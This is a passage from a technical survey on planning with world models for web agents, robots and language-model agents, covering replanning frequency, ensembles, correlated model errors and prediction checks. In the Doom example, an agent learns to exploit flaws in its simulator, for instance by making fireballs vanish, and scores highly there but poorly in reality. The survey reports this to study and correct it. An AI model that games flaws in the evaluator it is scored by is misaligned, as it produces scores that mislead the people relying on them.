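The agent looks at the real page after every click and never tries to press the made-up button. But each time it returns to the kettle page, the planner has the same state, candidates and simulator, so it ranks the candidates the same way. The agent can repeat this loop until it reaches its step limit.

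The simplest way to escape the loop is to record what the agent has tried. If the planner drops any action that has already failed on the same page, it chooses "Add to basket", with its score of 0.6, at step 3, after two wasted clicks. WebDreamer's rule of stopping after repeated actions also ends the loop, but it leaves the task unfinished.

Language agents often have such a record, because each new prompt includes the earlier actions and their results, but they don't always use it. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) analysed web agents built on small language models from 2025, mainly GPT-5 nano. In 10.4 per cent of the failures, the agent had carried out the same action more than three times despite feedback from the page. About a third of all the actions changed nothing on the page. A fixed rule that forbids repeating a failed action is more dependable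 than a line in the prompt, which the model may ignore.

Such a rule is harder to write for a robot, which never returns to exactly the same state and can replace a failed grasp with one a millimetre to the left that the simulator overrates just as much. The search can still exploit the simulator's errors from a slightly different starting state, and *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) warns that this can lead the search away from the actions in the training data.

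*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves an existing robot policy, π0.5, in charge and adds a monitor that estimates whether the policy is still making progress. When progress stalls, a planner uses a latent simulator to search for a correction over a horizon of H = 10, carries out five actions and returns control to the policy. If the policy has not recovered, the monitor calls the planner again. In 3,000 simulated attempts at ten kitchen tasks, the success rate rose from 72.6 to 81.5 per cent.

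On the task of putting a wine bottle on top of a cabinet, however, success fell by one percentage point. The simulator predicted grasps of the thin bottle that did not happen in the test environment, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. Replanning would search the same simulator, with the same errors. When the task was to put the same bottle on a rack, success rose from 53.0 to 73.7 per cent. Crosby and colleagues say the failures there were easier to recover from.

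Handing control back to the original policy can also break a loop, because that policy doesn't use the simulator and may choose a different action. This carries some risk, though, because across all ten tasks the planner rescued 369 attempts that would have failed and spoiled only 102 that would have succeeded. The more lasting fix is to correct the simulator, for example by fine-tuning it on new trajectories, as *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes.

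### Video simulators in a closed loop

The World-in-World benchmark, by Zhang and colleagues, judges video generators by whether an agent that plans with them completes more tasks, whereas researchers often judge them by how realistic the footage looks. The agent acts in a simulated environment and replans from what it then sees. On one task, where it has to find the spot from which a given photograph was taken, it carries out only the first part of the chosen plan before replanning.

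| Task | No video simulator | Best result with one |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Finding the spot shown in a photograph | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

All three rows compare the same vision-language model with and without simulated video. On the robot arm tasks, the model succeeded four more times in 200 attempts with simulated video. Zhang and colleagues think the gain was small because contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change of viewpoint. Agents observe and act repeatedly with or without a simulator, so the benchmark measures the effect of simulation but does not isolate the effect of replanning.

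Success depended more on how closely the generated video followed the agent's intended actions than on how realistic it looked. Fine-tuning the generator Wan2.1 on recordings labelled with actions raised success on the photograph task from 38.2 to 45.1 per cent. A generator that does not follow the actions may show much the same future for every candidate plan. The planner then has little basis for choosing between plans, and the problem recurs each time it replans from a new observation. Zhang and colleagues saw generators fail to follow actions in unfamiliar environments, or produce what their training videos usually showed.

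Agents also did better when they simulated more futures. With one generator, raising the average number of simulations per attempt from 3 to 11 increased the success rate for recognising objects from 53.4 to 61.0 per cent. At least over this range, the benefit of considering more options outweighed the added risk that a simulator error would decide the choice.

### Choosing K with a video planner

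*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) shows why looking again as often as possible (K = 1) may not be best. The paper describes VERA, a robot controller that combines two models. A video model takes recent camera images and usually a written instruction, and generates a short video of the robot doing the task. A second model works out which movements would produce the motion in the video. VERA follows a single generated video and doesn't compare several, so no search favors a video because its errors make it look better. The robot can still drift away from what the video shows.

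The researchers describe the choice of K as a tradeoff between feedback and smooth motion. With a small K, the robot has little time to drift before it generates a new video from the current scene. With a larger K, it moves more smoothly, and the time to generate each video is spread over more actions. A small K may make motion less smooth because each new video can show a different way of doing the task. If one video shows the robot passing a cup on the left and the next shows it passing on the right, a robot that switches videos after every movement may hesitate in front of the cup.

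In the paper's ablation experiment, the researchers varied only the number of actions the robot carried out per video. Performance rose with more actions at first, then fell when the robot went too long without a new observation. Observing too rarely did the most harm when errors in contact or in tracking the motion built up, so the researchers chose an intermediate number of actions.

In the main experiments, VERA predicts four compressed video frames and acts on one, so H = 4 and K = 1 in compressed frames. This is the smallest possible K in those units, but each compressed frame represents about four ordinary frames and can span several robot commands, so K = 1 can mean quite different things in different systems. Predicting eight compressed frames instead of four had limited benefit when the robot replanned often.

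Frequent replanning did not remove every error. On simple pushing and picking tasks with a real arm, VERA succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts, compared with 90 per cent for DreamZero, a model that predicts video and actions together. In VERA's failed attempts, the generated videos consistently showed the robot completing the task. The errors came from turning the video into movements, a step that generating a new video doesn't improve.

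### The time each search takes

Planning time also limits how small K can be. A search in Back on Track takes 108 milliseconds, and a real arm carries out four actions per search, so planning adds 27 milliseconds to each action. Crosby and colleagues compare this with two systems that generate video and take about 2 and 20 seconds per correction. Spread over four actions, these would add about half a second and five seconds to each action. The systems ran on different hardware with different policies, so this shows only the rough size of the gap. During pauses that long, the scene may also change before the robot acts.

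Even with the fast planner, the robot carried out 20 per cent fewer control steps within a 30-second limit than it did without a planner. It still opened a lunchbox in 60 per cent of 50 attempts, compared with 40 per cent of 120 attempts by the original policy alone.

Crosby and colleagues also tested a smaller K in simulation. Success was 81.0 per cent over 400 attempts when the planner carried out two actions per search, compared with 82.3 per cent with five. This difference of five attempts is too small to show that K = 2 was worse, but there was no sign that the additional searches helped.

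### Scoring a step the agent never reaches

An agent that replans often carries out only part of each plan that the planner scores. Planners built on LeWorldModel usually imagine H = 5 steps and score only the last one, by its distance from the goal. With K = 1, the agent replans after one action, so it never reaches the fifth step of any plan.

Suppose an agent is three steps from its goal, with H = 5 and K = 1. One plan goes straight to the goal and then waits two steps, while another waits two steps and then goes. Both end at the goal after five steps, so they get the same score, and a tiny simulator error can make the planner choose the second. The agent waits one step, then plans five steps ahead again, still three steps from the goal. It faces the same tie, so it can put off moving indefinitely.

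In Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, this kind of scoring made usable simulators look bad. They tested two repairs. Let D be the distance between an imagined state and the goal. The usual score is D at step H. Prefix scoring uses D at step K, the last step the agent will carry out. A running cost adds up D over the imagined steps. For the two plans in the example, the scores are as follows, and lower is better:

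| Plan | D after each of the five steps | Usual score | Prefix score | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, then wait | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Wait, then go | 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

Both repairs make the planner prefer going at once when going now and going later would otherwise score the same. In the experiments, prefix scoring fixed performance on Push-T and TwoRoom, and running costs fixed much of the problem on a broader set of standard tasks. Back on Track also sums its score over the whole imagined rollout, because this favours plans that make steady progress.

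These repairs do less when the agent must first move away from the goal. Rewarding early closeness then penalizes the right first move, just as it penalized the robot arm that had to move back from the shelf. Vesessook and Yang tested this on a version of TwoRoom with a distant door. Among planners that scored each plan with a single number, including those with a learned value, the best succeeded in 26.5 per cent of attempts. When the system instead chose a waypoint and a local controller moved the agent to it, it succeeded in 78.8 to 92.7 per cent. A much simpler method that retrieved the nearest match from the recordings also did well, so the data may account for part of that gain.

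Vesessook and Yang recommend that researchers report K and the step at which they score plans, along with the simulator's quality. Otherwise, readers may blame the simulator for a fault in how the planner uses it.

### Language agents that plan ahead or step by step

A language agent can choose only its next action, or write a whole plan and follow it until something fails. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches in two text-based worlds where the agent can't see everything at the start. In one, it has to find a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connect. In the other, it has to move a household object from one place to another.

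The step-by-step agent uses only what it has been told or has observed. It might move into an unexplored room, read the description and plan again. The full-plan agent guesses the missing facts, writes a complete plan to reach the goal, and replans only if the environment rejects an action, so its K varies. In some of the coin tests, the full-plan agent also received statistics about the building, such as "83 per cent of the time, room 3 is to the west of room 8".

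Across three language models, the two approaches solved similar shares of the problems, but full plans generally led to many more failed actions. Without the statistics, full plans saved only a few model calls, because the guesses were usually wrong and the agent had to replan often. With the statistics, they needed about 40 per cent fewer calls than step-by-step planning.

The step-by-step agents never received the statistics, so the 40 per cent reflects both longer plans and better information. The statistics were as reliable as they could be, since Huang and colleagues computed them from the test problems. When the agents had to write down their assumptions in a formal planning language, they treated the likely connections almost as facts. Huang and colleagues did not test wrong statistics, but an agent that relies on statistics this heavily would probably build wrong ones into every new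 plan until an action failed.

In a mixed approach, the agent started with full plans and switched to step-by-step planning after a certain number of failures. When the language model wrote the actions itself, this reduced failed actions and needed almost as few calls as full plans did. The switch limits how long the agent can keep guessing, whatever the cause of the failures.

### Revising a whole plan before acting

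Simulation can also replace some real feedback. In *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026), an agent uses tools such as search services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to call outside programs. The agent drafts a call, a simulator predicts the reply, and the agent revises its plan based on the prediction. The agent makes the real calls only when the plan is complete. The design allows it to adjust the plan if a real call fails, but Ganapavarapu and Patel did not test this because of its cost.

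They compared these agents with ReAct, a common method in which the agent reads each real result before choosing the next call. Each of the 24 tasks involved tools from two or three services. The table shows SPIRAL-Exec, one of the simulating agents, with the open model gpt-oss-120b as its simulator. A language model judged how well the answers fulfilled the tasks and how accurate the tool inputs were.

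| | ReAct, gpt-oss-120b | Simulated plan, gpt-oss-120b | ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Simulated plan, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task fulfilment score | 46.8 | 32.8 | 66.6 | 46.1 |
| Accuracy of tool inputs | 31.3 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 48.6 |
| Real calls that ran successfully | 77.7% | 100% | 83.7% | 100% |
| Real calls per task | 7.0 | 2.4 | 29.8 | 1.9 |
| Tokens per task | 50,000 | 90,400 | 99,100 | 98,800 |
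| Seconds per task | 64 | 65 | 215 | 88 |

All the calls in the simulated plans ran without an error, but the agents completed the tasks less well. A simulator can probably help an agent choose a suitable tool and format its request correctly. It can't reliably supply the information a real service would return, which later calls may depend on. If a search returns an unexpected list of papers, ReAct can adapt its next call, while an agent following a simulated plan continues with steps based on an imagined list.

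Other simulators gave mixed results. With gpt-oss-120b as the planner, a small model trained to simulate tools raised token use to about six times that of ReAct. Ganapavarapu and Patel propose an additional measure that rewards agents for making few calls and having few of them fail. Adding it to the overall score moved ReAct with Claude Sonnet 4.6 from first to sixth of seven agents. The measure is useful where calls are expensive or can do damage, but it can favour an agent that makes a few successful calls and leaves much of the task undone.

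### Plans that look worse after revision

Replanning can also make a plan less coherent. Aghzal and colleagues tested this on 104 tasks on live websites. Their agent listed subgoals, tried to achieve each one, and revised the list once if it got stuck. They compared the lists with subgoals that experts had marked as essential.

After revision, plans in ordinary language matched 56.1 per cent of the expert steps exactly, down from 60.6 per cent, and the share of the agent's steps that matched no expert step rose from 29.4 to 35.0 per cent. Plans in a formal planning language changed differently, with the share of missing expert steps rising from 2.2 to 14.5 per cent.

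Yet the agents completed more subgoals and more tasks with the revised plans. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that exploring the site helped the agents write plans they could carry out. A plan that resembles an expert's doesn't help much if the agent can't find the buttons it needs. Even with the experts' own subgoals, the main agent succeeded on only 36.4 per cent of the tasks, so carrying out the plan was often the harder part. The benefit varied by model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little. The agents revised their plans only once, so the study doesn't show whether further revisions would keep helping or would make the plans drift further from the task.

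### Actions the agent cannot undo

With K = 1, the agent still takes one action based on a prediction before it can check the result. If that action submits an order or spills a chemical, the next observation comes too late to prevent it. The tests by Huang and colleagues don't cover this risk, because their environments reject impossible actions and leave everything unchanged, so a failed action only requires another round of planning. They suggest full plans where mistakes are easy to undo, such as a wrong click on a familiar website, and step-by-step planning where mistakes are hard to undo, such as in a laboratory procedure. They have not tested either recommendation in such settings.

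Some mistakes also give no sign that anything is wrong. *SIMMER*, a benchmark of kitchen tasks for language models, tests for these latent failures, which let a plan continue but prevent it from achieving its goal. For example, a robot might put raw chicken on a board and later cut salad on the same board. Every action succeeds, and the kitchen looks normal each time the robot checks. Replanning more often wouldn't help unless the robot also kept track of what had touched the board.

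An agent can adjust K to the risk by carrying out several reversible actions in a row and checking the actual state again just before an irreversible one. It then decides using up-to-date information, but its prediction of what the irreversible action will do is still untested.

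## Sampling several imagined futures for each action

A planner can simulate an irreversible action more than once before the agent takes it. WebDreamer, for example, simulates each click several times and averages the scores. The average varies less than a single score, but whether it is more accurate depends on how much of the error the simulations share.

### More futures or more candidates

A planner limited to 100 simulations might test 100 candidate actions once each, or ten actions ten times each. The planner is more likely to include a good action if it tests more of them, but it is also more likely that an error will make a bad action score too high. If it instead runs more simulations per action, each score is less noisy, so the planner is less likely to choose an action whose score is high by chance.

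*Search or Scoring?* (2026) estimates the size of this effect. Suppose that N candidates are about equally good in reality, and that each predicted score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The highest-scoring candidate's score then overstates its true value by roughly σ√(2 ln N). This formula gives slightly high values for small N. With σ = 0.3, the exact average overstatement is about 0.46 for ten candidates and 0.75 for a hundred. Averaging n independent simulations per candidate divides the overstatement by √n, so ten simulations each reduce it to about 0.15 for ten candidates.

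A wider search is still the right remedy when the simulator's errors are small compared with the gap between good and bad actions, because a planner that fails in that case probably never tried a good action. When the errors are large, the highest-scoring of many candidates is usually the one with the most overestimated value, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. The derivation of this effect assumes a fixed list of candidates, whereas the cross-entropy method can shift its sampling toward an error once it has found one.

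### Chance in the world and ignorance in the simulator

Two simulations of the same action can differ because the world itself is unpredictable. For example, another customer may buy the shop's last blue kettle before the agent reaches the checkout. If the simulator has learned how often this happens, it produces both outcomes in the right proportions, and the average score is a good estimate of what the action is worth. Researchers call this unpredictability aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data does not remove it.

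The simulator may also lack a fact that is already settled, such as whether the "Today's offers" page features the kettle. More data could remove this epistemic uncertainty. *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) makes the same distinction for video generators, whose uncertainty can come from a vague prompt, randomness in the physical world or limited training data.

The spread among one simulator's samples does not show whether an outcome is random or the simulator is missing information. Missing information may make the samples differ, as real randomness would. It may also produce the same error in every sample, in which case the samples agree and the spread gives no sign of the error.

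In the kettle example, whether more simulations help depends on how often the simulator makes up the button. The scorer gave "Today's offers" 0.9 with the made-up button and would have given it about 0.1 without, compared with 0.6 for "Add to basket". Averaged over very many simulations, the wrong link wins only if the button appears in more than 62.5 per cent of them. If it appears in half, one simulation misleads the planner 50 per cent of the time, and sixteen mislead it about 11 per cent of the time. If it appears in 80 per cent, one simulation misleads the planner 80 per cent of the time, and sixteen mislead it about 92 per cent of the time.

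### The variance of an average

The error of each simulation has a part that every simulation of that action shares and a part that is new each time. Let σ² be the total variance of the error, and let ρ (rho) be the share of it that comes from the common part. This share is also the correlation between the errors of two simulations. An average of n simulations keeps the common part whole and averages out the rest, so its variance is

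σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The second term shrinks toward zero as n grows, but the first does not change, so the variance never falls below σ²ρ however many simulations the planner runs. With σ = 0.3, the typical error of the average is as follows.

| Correlation ρ | 1 simulation | 4 simulations | 16 simulations | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
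| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.289 | 0.286 | 0.285 |

A set of n correlated simulations is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.9, a thousand simulations are worth only about 1.1 independent ones.

The formula describes errors that average zero across situations, but a simulator may also overrate actions in general. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which derives the formula for averages of language-model judgments, adds the square of this overall bias to get the full expected squared error. Averaging does not reduce that term either.

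An overall bias is harmless to a planner, however, if it raises every candidate's score by the same amount, because only the differences between scores affect the choice. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) separates the prediction error that is common to all candidates from the error that differs between them. The study followed LeWorldModel over ten rounds of training, using 300 candidate plans from each of 64 starting points. Training mostly removed the common error, which cancels out when a planner compares actions. On Push-T, total prediction error fell by 82 per cent, the common part by 88 per cent and the differing part by 22 per cent. On a task of moving a cube, the common part fell by 32 per cent and the differing part by 1 per cent.

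### When averaging makes a wrong choice more certain

Suppose a planner must choose between two actions. Action A is worth 0.5, but its simulated scores centre on 0.8. Action B is worth 0.6, and the simulator gets it right on average. Each simulation adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the planner picks the action with the higher average score.

With one simulation of each action, A scores 0.2 higher than B on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42, so B still scores higher fairly often. With sixteen simulations of each, that standard deviation falls to about 0.11, and B hardly ever scores higher. If the simulator had no bias, B would score 0.1 higher on average, and sixteen simulations of each would help the planner choose correctly.

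| | One simulation each | Sixteen simulations each |
|---|---|---|
| Biased simulator: planner picks A, the worse action | 68% | 97% |
| Unbiased simulator: planner picks B, the better action | 59% | 83% |

In both rows, averaging makes the planner follow the simulator's average prediction more reliably. Every sample shares the bias in A's score, so adding samples makes the planner more likely to act on it. It also makes the evidence look stronger, since sixteen simulations that mostly favour A seem more convincing than one. To detect the mistake, the planner needs a prediction from another source.

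### Ensembles and trajectory sampling

One such source is one or more additional simulators. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) combines several neural networks with repeated sampling in a method called PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). PETS separates randomness in the environment from uncertainty due to limited data.

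PETS trains an ensemble of five networks, each on a different random sample of the data, an approach MBPO later used. Each network predicts a probability distribution for the next state, which represents randomness in the environment. The networks tend to disagree where data is scarce, so their disagreement represents uncertainty due to limited data.

To score a sequence of actions, PETS starts twenty imagined copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each to one of the networks. At every step, each particle moves to a state drawn at random from its network's prediction. The score is the average reward over the particles. The planner uses the cross-entropy method to search for a good sequence, carries out its first action and replans (K = 1).

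In one version of PETS, each particle keeps the same network for the whole rollout, so chance and ignorance can be measured separately. Suppose a pushed ball ends up 9 to 11 centimetres away in four particles from one network, and 19 to 21 centimetres away in four from another. The spread within each group reflects the randomness the networks predict, and the distance between the groups reflects ignorance. Resampling the first network alone would show only the 2-centimetre spread.

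On a simulated two-legged runner, PETS needed about an eighth as much real experience as soft actor-critic. Chua and colleagues also removed its parts one at a time. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except the simple cart-pole. A single probabilistic network and an ensemble of deterministic networks, which each predict one fixed outcome, came next, and a single deterministic network did worst. The method of moving the particles mattered much less than the choice of networks.

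PETS averages over its five networks and does not penalise an action on which they disagree. An error that makes an action look better than it is therefore still counts for about a fifth of the score if one network makes it, and in full if all five do. Other designs use the disagreement directly, as MACURA does to end a rollout early.

The same idea works for text. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of spotting wrong answers from a language model. One draws ten answers from the same model and treats disagreement among them as a warning. The other draws two answers from each of five models and compares their meaning. The first fails when a model repeats the same wrong answer. But even in the 5 per cent of cases where a model was most consistent, its wrong answers differed more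 from the other models' answers than its right answers did.

Each warning signal's score measures how well it separated right from wrong answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a set of short factual questions, including other models raised the score from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains were largest where correct answers tend to look alike and smaller where many answers are acceptable, because models then disagree even when all are right. Descriptions of a web page may have this problem, since two accurate ones can mention different things.

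### Ensembles that agree on a wrong future

Disagreement between networks can also disappear partway through a rollout while the error keeps growing. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found this in the latent simulator behind Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from images. They trained five extra networks to predict the simulator's next internal state and used the differences between their predictions to measure the simulator's uncertainty. They then ran 50-step rollouts on four simulated control tasks, from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, and compared the predicted body positions with those a physics engine produced for the same actions.

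When rollouts started from unfamiliar states, the five networks disagreed strongly at first. The disagreement then fell quickly to the level seen from familiar states, although the predicted body positions were drifting further from the true ones. Berger and colleagues think that the simulator pulls its rollouts toward situations that were well covered in training, whether or not the real robot would reach them. The networks agree in those situations, so their disagreement no longer signals the error. The trained agent often did well in these familiar situations, and the simulator systematically overestimated the reward.

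When an ensemble predicted joint positions and speeds directly, without images, its rollouts from unfamiliar states instead became unstable, and the networks' predictions visibly disagreed. The evidence for the pull toward familiar states comes mostly from inspecting plots, and Berger and colleagues present the pull as an observation. If it is real, a planner should give the most weight to disagreement near the start of a rollout, before the predicted states return to familiar ones.

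### How strongly the errors of language models correlate

The value of repeated sampling depends on ρ, which recent measurements found to be high for language models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports results from 15 models with openly available weights, which gave about 2.5 million answers to 529 questions asking for rough estimates of quantities. The errors of two answers by the same model to the same question had a correlation of 0.906. By the formula above, thirty answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones, and combining them reduced the error by a median of 1.7 per cent. If each model's answers had scattered around the true value instead of a wrong one, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent.

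Once Fortuna and Bertalanič accounted for the average error on each question, the remaining errors in the repeated answers were uncorrelated. The answers were independent samples centred on the wrong value. Letting the models see one another's answers and revise their own cut disagreement within a group by 93 per cent but left the shared error unchanged.

A planner that uses one language model as its simulator would gain little from repeated sampling if its errors were as correlated as these. Three simulations would be worth about 1.07 independent ones. This result may not carry over to web planners, because the models were estimating quantities rather than predicting web pages, and they were fairly small, with extended reasoning switched off. On 15 questions about how many objects a container holds, the shared part of the error was smaller, and one model cut its error by 21.7 per cent with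 thirty answers.

*Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar result in a task closer to simulation, where language models predicted how a physical quantity changes over space and time. The smallest model, with about 1 billion parameters, made errors that grew over a ten-step rollout and kept appearing in the same places even after averaging twenty repeats. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters made smaller errors, spread more evenly.

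Mixing different models lowers the correlation, but often only modestly. In the estimation study, it fell to 0.591 for two different models, so thirty such answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Combining five models of similar accuracy gave 6.6 per cent less error than sampling each one repeatedly. However, none of 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than repeated answers from the most accurate model, because adding a weaker model reduces accuracy as well as adding variety.

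Other studies find similar overlap in errors among larger models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they had different developers and designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

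A majority vote can even reject a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

Shared ignorance may not explain all of the pattern in tests like these. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) points to shared random seeds, shared prompts and a preference for certain answer letters. A model that favours "A", for example, can get questions whose answer is A right without being able to solve them. None of these studies measured video generators. In World-in-World, Zhang and colleagues saw a tendency to produce whatever the training videos usually showed. This tendency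 would probably recur from sample to sample, but no measurement has confirmed it.

### Making the simulator more random

Sampling can also make the imagined futures vary more than the simulator's own predictions would. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in an earlier paper also called *World Models*, tried this with an agent that learned entirely inside its simulator. In the task, taken from the video game Doom, monsters throw fireballs from the far side of a room, and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. An average score of 750 counts as solving the task.

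The simulator learned from 10,000 recordings of random play. It predicts a probability distribution and samples the next state from it. Raising a setting called the temperature widens the distribution, which makes the futures less predictable.

In early experiments, the agent exploited the simulator by moving in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing in some rollouts, or that made fireballs vanish as they formed. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent at each of five temperatures and averaged its score over 100 attempts in the real game.

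| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random actions | – | 210 |

The two agents that had nearly perfect scores in the simulator did slightly worse in the real game than an agent acting at random. The agent trained at a temperature of 1.15, which made the simulator harder than the real game, did better in the real game than in training. A trick that depends on the simulator responding in one exact way is unreliable when the response varies, so training rewards it less. The agent also has to cope with fireballs that a nearly deterministic simulator would never produce.

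Too much randomness can make the simulated game too hard to learn much from. At a temperature of 1.30, this cut the agent's real score by almost a third to 753, barely enough to count as a solution. The agent also played more cautiously, and its scores varied less between attempts. Only the scores in the real game showed which temperature was best, since the simulator's own scores fell as the temperature rose.

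Extra randomness did not help in the same way when the aim was to average a language model's answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the sampling temperature of four models from 0.4 to 1.0. This made the answers about four times as spread out, but they still scattered around the same wrong value, and the error of a group's combined answer changed by about 1 per cent at most. In Doom, by contrast, the randomness let the simulator produce outcomes it had been leaving out and changed which behaviour the agent learned.

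### Requiring a plan to beat the default

A planner can also use repeated simulations to decide whether to rely on its search. In *Second Thoughts*, Tran and Yu (2026) start from an agent with a learned policy and a stochastic latent simulator. The policy provides a default action at every step, and the planner replaces it only when its own plan looks better by a clear margin.

The planner searches over 256 action sequences with H = 8, averaging four rollouts for each, and refines them over four rounds. The winner's average is by then too flattering, because the search picked it partly for its lucky rollouts. Tran and Yu therefore discard those scores and run four fresh rollouts of the winning plan. They also run four rollouts of the sequence the policy would follow. These four differ only through the simulator's randomness, since the actions are the same each time, so their standard deviation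 shows how much a score can vary by chance. The agent carries out the plan's first action only if

average score of the plan − average score of the default > 2 × standard deviation of the default's scores.

Otherwise, it follows the policy. In either case, it plans again at the next step.

Tran and Yu used the planner only while the agent was gathering experience, and tested the resulting policy without it. On three Meta-World tasks that need precise handling, success averaged 53 per cent with this method and 32 per cent when the agent always followed the planner. Most of the gain came from an assembly task, where success rose from 29 to 75 per cent. On a task of inserting an object by hand, it fell from 53 to 49 per cent.

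They also tested the planner's decisions by returning the simulated robot to 1,800 earlier states and continuing for 50 steps. In 1,054 of these, the policy alone would have failed. Planning turned 44 of those failures into successes with the rule and 25 without it. In the other 746, where the policy alone would have succeeded, planning caused 13 failures with the rule and 31 without it. Out of 1,800 states, planning therefore had a net loss of 6 successes without the rule and a net gain of 31 with it.

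The margin is only a rough guide to whether a plan will help. Tran and Yu executed both the planned action and the policy's action from the same states. The plan did better in about 24 per cent of the cases with the smallest margins and 42 per cent of those with the largest, so even a plan that looked far better than the policy's action usually failed to improve on it. The rule also saves no computation, since the agent has to finish the search before it can reject the result.

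Tran and Yu state that the repeated rollouts do not capture "model bias shared by all rollouts". In the earlier choice between A and B, suppose B is the default and A is the plan. The simulator overrates A by 0.3 and so places it 0.2 ahead. With noise of 0.3 per simulation, the plan needs a lead of about 0.6, and the rule usually rejects it. If the noise is only 0.05, the required lead drops to about 0.1, and the rule accepts the worse action nearly every time, even though the simulator's bias is unchanged.

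## Checking predictions against real observations

A single real observation can expose a simulator error that repeated simulation cannot reveal because every sample shares it. An agent can store its prediction before acting and compare it with what it sees afterward. Replanning alone uses the new observation only as the starting point for the next search, while a prediction check also uses it as evidence about the simulator.

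### The loop

Before each action, the agent stores the simulator's prediction of the result. It then acts and compares what happens with the prediction. If they agree on everything that matters, the agent continues its plan. If they disagree, it can replan from the real state, rely on the simulator less in similar situations, or repair whatever produced the wrong prediction.

In the kettle example, replanning alone let the agent click "Today's offers" repeatedly. If the agent also compares the page it predicted with the page that loads, which shows garden furniture, it can add a line to the simulator's prompt, such as "The offers page shows garden furniture and no kettle". The next simulation of that click should then score about 0.1, and the planner should choose "Add to basket". A rule against repeating failed actions would also have prevented the second click, but the note also corrects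 simulations of other routes to that page, such as a link in the site's menu.

The stored prediction has to be for the action the agent actually takes, or the check would compare one action's outcome with the prediction for another. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldEvolver, a system in which the agent drafts an action, reads the simulator's prediction for it, and may then choose a different action. If it does, the simulator makes a new prediction for that action before the agent carries it out.

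### Measuring agreement

The strictest test is exact match, which requires the predicted and observed texts to be identical apart from trivial formatting. It suits environments that describe their states in fixed phrases. Li and colleagues report that trained simulators predict about 99 per cent of single steps correctly in two such environments. On an ordinary web page, a new date or a reworded sentence would make a prediction fail the test.

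Less strict measures give partial credit. Token F1 measures how many words the two texts share. Embedding similarity compares lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. A latent simulator's predicted features can be compared with those of a real camera image in much the same way. A language model can also rate how well the two texts match.

All of these measures can give a high score to a prediction that lacks the one detail the agent needs. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond State Consistency* by removing details from descriptions of real states. One version omitted details that did not affect the agent's next action. The other omitted only the object that action required, such as the product the agent was about to click in a list of search results. A useful measure should give the first version the higher score.

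| Measure (higher means closer to the real state) | Irrelevant details missing | Needed object missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Word overlap (token F1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Embedding similarity (BERTScore) | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Agreement on the next action | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| BehR | 0.76 | 0.10 |

Word overlap, embedding similarity and the GPT-4o judge all rated the useless version higher, because removing one object changes very little of the text. Exact match counted both versions as wrong. Only the two measures based on what the agent would do next ranked the versions correctly.

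BehR, short for Behavior Consistency Reward, starts from a recording of what an agent did next in the real environment. A separate language model, the reference agent, estimates how probable that action is after the real state and after the predicted one. Let ℓ_real and ℓ_pred be the average log-probabilities of the action's tokens (words or pieces of words) in the two cases. Then

BehR = −|ℓ_pred − ℓ_real|,

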